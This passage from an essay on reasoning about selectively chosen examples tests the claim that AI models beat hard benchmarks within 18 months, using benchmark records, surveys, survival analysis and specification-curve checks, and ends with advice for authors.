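The writer gives no selection rule, but probably remembered these benchmarks because scores on them rose so fast. If so, the writer selected on the outcome. Geddes showed how this can mislead, using an argument about economic development. Labour repression seemed to go with growth among a few fast-growing countries, but she found little sign of that link across a much wider set of developing countries. Someone who studied only quickly solved benchmarks could similarly conclude that automatic marking leads to fast progress, even though many benchmarks with slow progress can also be marked automatically.

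Tracing the FrontierMath Tier 4 scores to their source shows that the first and last come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes 50 problems, two of them public, and reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the other 48. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 staff found faults in two problems that had affected earlier scores, and that at least one fault was in the automatic grader. Epoch later replaced the set with a corrected one. Faulty problems lower scores, so part of the rise may come from the correction. The correction can't explain most of the rise, because even if half of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would become only 10%.

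OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of those 48 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives some evidence that this access isn't why OpenAI's models did well. GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven of the 28 problems OpenAI could see (25%) and 11 of the 20 it couldn't (55%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and cheating would produce a difference in the opposite direction.

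For ARC-AGI-2, the problem is the start date. The 3.0% score dates from May 2025, but the benchmark came out in March. The rise took about 16 months from the date of that score but nearly 18 from the benchmark's release, which only just meets the limit.

It also matters who ran the test. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. A writer who compares an earlier score from an independent tester with a later one from a company could therefore show ten points of progress that came only from the change of tester.

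Figures in surveys also need to be checked against their original sources. Akhtar and colleagues list GPQA Diamond as having 564 questions, but it has 198. An error like this is a reason to redo the calculation, but not always to reject the result. With the right number, their formula gives a saturation index of about 0.88 instead of 0.80, which leaves the benchmark in the same category.

### Finding the denominator

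The writer gives two cases, so a reader needs to know how many benchmarks there were to choose from. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear rules and usable leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. Of those 60, 29 were highly saturated, including 42.9% of the benchmarks less than two years old.

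It would be wrong to quote 42.9% as the share of benchmarks that models solve within two years, because many of these benchmarks weren't hard to begin with and a saturated benchmark isn't necessarily solved. But the share that saturate within two years could be higher, since a benchmark that is unsaturated at six months may still saturate before it is two years old.

The count also depends on the number of questions used for each test in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the actual number, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. This makes small differences between models look less certain. For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, they use about 22. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on it, which gives a saturation index of 0.92. With all 500 questions in the formula, the index falls to about 0.14, and MATH-500 moves from the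 most saturated of five categories to the second least saturated.

Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same category after that change, although most of the others move to a neighbouring one. The order of the benchmarks changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of how the benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

An older and much larger survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), examined 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, using results from the website Papers With Code. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results from at least three different dates. The rest have hardly any history from which to judge whether progress was fast or slow.

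Ott and colleagues grouped 1,079 curves of record scores by shape, using only curves with at least five records spread over a year or more.

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a late jump | 241 | 22% |

The 35% includes both benchmarks that models had nearly solved and benchmarks on which progress stalled or researchers lost interest, so it doesn't by itself show that models solve benchmarks quickly. The late jumps are a warning to sceptics, since models can suddenly do well on a benchmark after years of little progress.

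The catalogue was also incomplete. Ott and colleagues randomly sampled 365 of the 7,595 papers connected with 20 randomly chosen datasets. They found 14 that set new records, whether or not the catalogue listed them, which implies about 291 such papers overall. The catalogue had 95, or about a third, but because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, anything from about 20% to 54% is plausible. Missing records would make progress look slower than it was.

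### Searching for the other side

A fair search for opposing cases takes as long as the search for supporting ones and uses equally specific search terms. Searching for unsolved benchmarks leads to *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, a list by the company Snorkel AI. The best scores on it include 64.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 38.2% on Agents' Last Exam and 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI. Snorkel AI chose these benchmarks because models hadn't solved them, so the list can't show how often benchmarks get solved, and neither can the writer's two cases.

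A search for solved benchmarks leads to CodeSOTA's *Saturated & Legacy Benchmarks*. It lists benchmarks with no significant improvement in two years or more, including some that researchers have abandoned. One is a 2019 competition in document layout analysis, where the top score stayed at about 0.92 out of 1 after people moved to newer tests. The unchanged score doesn't show whether further progress would have been easy.

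A quicker and less biased method is to look up the cases most closely related to the chosen ones. ARC-AGI-2, for example, replaced ARC-AGI, which came out in November 2019. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of ARC-AGI's tasks, and no system passed 80% until December 2024, five years after its release, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a great deal of computing power. Akhtar and colleagues still describe ARC-AGI as unsaturated, which newer results have made out of date, but it remains a clear counterexample to the 18-month limit.

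GPQA Diamond is another. Epoch AI lists a best score of 87% in July 2025, 20 months after the benchmark's release. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits it with "remarkable staying power", though it had clearly saturated by May 2026.

Opposing cases can also show that a solved benchmark covers less than its name suggests. In OpenAI's tables, GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. A model may do well on old vulnerabilities partly because people have already written about them.

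### Counting under a fixed rule

The best way to test the claim is to apply one rule to every benchmark in a public catalogue. Anyone can try this with Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024), which offers its data as a spreadsheet. But the catalogue is itself selective. Epoch AI began with GPQA Diamond and the hardest level of MATH, partly because models hadn't yet saturated them, and later added harder tests. Benchmarks that models had solved before Epoch AI started would be missing, which makes benchmarks seem to take longer to solve than they do.

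The count below is partial. It covers entries in Akhtar and colleagues' list of 60 that clearly meet the definition of hard and have well-documented scores. Different versions of a benchmark have separate rows. A full count would need a launch score and a dated series of later scores for every entry.

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Later score | 90% within 18 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
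| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Near zero | About 20% in 2020 | No |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 50.3% in June 2022 | No |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | About 84% in March 2025 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 13.4% | 61.4% in September 2026 | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% | 95.0% in September 2026 | Yes |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% in September 2026 | Yes, but under 18 months old |

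Akhtar and colleagues list MATH-500 and date it to March 2021, when the full MATH benchmark came out. OpenAI researchers picked the 500 problems in 2023, when one of their systems could already solve 78% of them. If it were dated to 2023, MATH-500 wouldn't count as hard, so the table uses the original benchmark.

Leaving out new benchmarks only when they are unsolved inflates the success rate. Suppose ten benchmarks are a year old and models have solved three. An auditor who counts those three and excludes the other seven as too new will report a success rate of 100%. To avoid this, the auditor can count only benchmarks that have been out for the full 18 months, whether or not models have solved them. At the end of September 2026, this limits the count to benchmarks released before April 2025, which excludes FrontierMath Tier 4, the writer's best example. Of the remaining five, models solved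 one within 18 months.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, makes better use of the data. Each benchmark stays in the calculation for as long as people have been able to observe it. FrontierMath Tier 4 then counts as solved at 14 months, and any benchmark still unsolved at that age counts against the claim. This gives two out of the six benchmarks in the table.

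FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom introduced in 2026, hardly affects either result. We can't tell from Astra's 3% in the first weeks what scores will be after 18 months. ARC-AGI-3 is also too new, and whether Astra has solved it depends on the harness.

Two other hard benchmarks don't fit into the table because their tests had faults. FrontierMath's easier problems, in Tiers 1 to 3, came out in November 2024, and their 18 months ended before Epoch published corrections. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the uncorrected version. In the human-checked version of SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks from 2023, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. Counting both benchmarks as unsolved would change the result from one in five to one in seven.

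Abandoned benchmarks also belong in a separate group, since a score that nobody tries to beat isn't evidence of difficulty. So do benchmarks whose makers keep changing the questions. Snorkel AI describes Terminal-Bench 4.0 as continuously updated, so a low score can mean that the test got harder, not that the models failed to improve.

The five benchmarks aren't a random sample, because famous benchmarks are the easiest to document. Even if they were, one success in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The partial count shows that two fast cases are a poor basis for the claim, since slower cases of similar standing are easy to find, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

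Random sampling doesn't work well with so few cases either. If models eventually solved 40% of hard benchmarks, about one in six random samples of five would contain either no solved benchmarks or at least four. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) therefore recommends choosing a few cases deliberately, according to where they stand in the wider population. A typical case helps to explain how something usually happens, an extreme case shows how far it can go, and a deviant case, which doesn't fit the pattern, can reveal what an explanation has missed. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good extreme case, and is misleading only when a writer presents it as typical.

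### Changing one choice at a time

Any count depends on definitions, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2020) developed specification-curve analysis to deal with this. Researchers list all the reasonable ways to analyse their data, carry out every one, and show the results together in order of size. They also test whether the whole set of results could have come about by chance. Simonsohn and his colleagues used the method to reanalyse a study that claimed hurricanes with female names kill more people. They tried 1,728 combinations of choices, and only a small share gave a statistically significant result.

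A small version of this check for the benchmark claim varies which years to include, what score counts as solved, and whether to count FrontierMath Tier 4.

| Benchmarks included | Score needed | Without Tier 4 | With Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All release years | 90% | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| All release years | 80% | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Released since 2025 | 80% or 90% | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

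Lowering the threshold to 80% adds GPQA Diamond, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 84% in March 2025. The results range from 20% to 67%. Only the last cell supports the word "most", and it is based on three benchmarks. Removing either of the writer's two favourites from that cell lowers its result to 50%.

The table gives the writer some support for claiming that AI systems have been beating hard benchmarks faster since 2025. The three oldest benchmarks all missed the limit, while two of the three newest met it. The claim may well be right, and it would fit the evidence of faster progress since 2024, though that evidence also depends on the choice of start date.

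A list of solved benchmarks can give the false impression that models are solving benchmarks faster. Any benchmark from January 2025 that models had solved by September 2026 was solved within 20 months, while one from 2019 could have taken almost seven years. A writer who plots only solved benchmarks will therefore tend to find that recent ones lasted a shorter time, even if the pace hasn't changed. To test for a trend, the writer would have to compare the share of each year's benchmarks that models had solved by the same age, counting the unsolved ones too.

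### What a reader can do in ten minutes

Few readers will carry out a full count, but they can do several of the steps in about ten minutes. Restating the claim takes one minute and often shows that the examples support only a narrower conclusion. Checking whether the author explains how the examples came about takes another minute. If the author gives a source, tracing one example, preferably the most striking, takes perhaps three or four minutes.

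The reader can best use the remaining time to search once for an example closely related to that one, such as the previous version of the same benchmark or another forecast by the same person. For the claim about benchmarks, looking up the first ARC-AGI would be enough to find a case that took five years. Finally, the reader can leave out the strongest example and check whether the argument still works.

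Finding the denominator may take minutes if a survey exists and days if it doesn't. Sampling, counting under a fixed rule and trying many definitions are jobs for the author, or for a critic who wants to replace the claim with a better one. A reader who has done only the quick steps can conclude that the evidence is weak, but not that the claim is false.

### Objections

A random sample can be enough when a full survey would take too much work. Akhtar and colleagues needed 23 researchers to annotate 60 benchmarks, which nobody can expect of an essayist. If an author checked 20 of the 60 at random, the estimated share that fit a claim would usually be within about 18 percentage points of the true share. For a sample of 20 from several thousand, the margin is about 22 points. Even that would separate a claim that is true of 20% of cases from one that is true of 70%. AI Impacts couldn't sample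 technologies at random, but it helped readers by saying which way its set was skewed. An author who can't check even a small sample can make a smaller claim, which takes no extra work.

A harder problem is that people disagree about which population the examples should represent, and counting can't settle this. Someone interested in the progress of research might count every benchmark equally, while someone choosing a test for a new product would care mainly about the popular ones. The choice can matter a great deal because usage is very uneven. Ott and colleagues found that the top 10% of language-processing datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

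Some choices of population are worse than others, even when people disagree about which is best. A population of only solved benchmarks, for example, is wrong for any claim about how often models solve benchmarks. An author can report the results for two or three reasonable populations instead of choosing one without saying so. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the choice, as it does in the table above.

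The most serious objection is that people can use demands for representative evidence to dismiss real warnings. A company whose system has caused harm could call every incident an anecdote and ask for a survey that would take years. The second *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report says, for example, that criminals' use of AI-generated content for scams and blackmail is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

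Restating the claim guards against demands for a representative sample where none is needed. One example is enough to prove "this has happened" or "this can happen," so a critic who responds by asking for a representative sample has misunderstood the claim or is avoiding it. One documented case can also be enough to justify action when the possible harm is great and the precaution is easy to take. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted only 14 months, so someone designing a safety test that has to stay useful for two years should plan to replace it sooner, even if most hard benchmarks last much longer.

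Outsiders who report an AI system's failure usually don't know how many times people have used the system, but the company that runs it does, so requests for that number should also go to the company. Reassuring examples need the same checks as alarming ones, and a company that says a failure is rare should support that claim by publishing the number of uses and how it looked for failures.

Still, policymakers have to divide limited money and attention between risks, so they need at least a rough idea of how common each one is.

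### Advice for authors

Authors can spare readers most of this work, chiefly by adding a sentence on how they found the examples, including where they looked, for how long and what they left out. Readers learned more from Garfinkel's later account of how he had picked his six examples than from his "cherry-picked" label. An author who simply remembered the examples can say so. It also helps to write down the definition and the list of candidates before looking up the outcomes.

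When an example only explains an idea, the author should label it as an illustration and say where the evidence for the idea is. It also helps to say whether the case is typical or extreme, because readers are likely to assume it is typical.

Finally, authors should include the strongest contrary case they know. For the benchmark claim, Humanity's Last Exam is a better choice than an obscure test that researchers abandoned, because it is famous and recent, and many companies still report scores on it. If an author can't think of a contrary case, it is more likely that they haven't searched long enough than that the rule has no exceptions.

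A writer who followed this advice could replace the original claim with something like: "On at least two benchmarks, the best scores rose from 5% or less in mid-2025 to over 90% by September 2026. I chose these benchmarks because they are the fastest cases I know. Humanity's Last Exam is older than both, and the best score on its text questions is still only 61%." This version is less quotable, but readers can check every part of it, and they still learn that models can master a very hard test in little more than a year.
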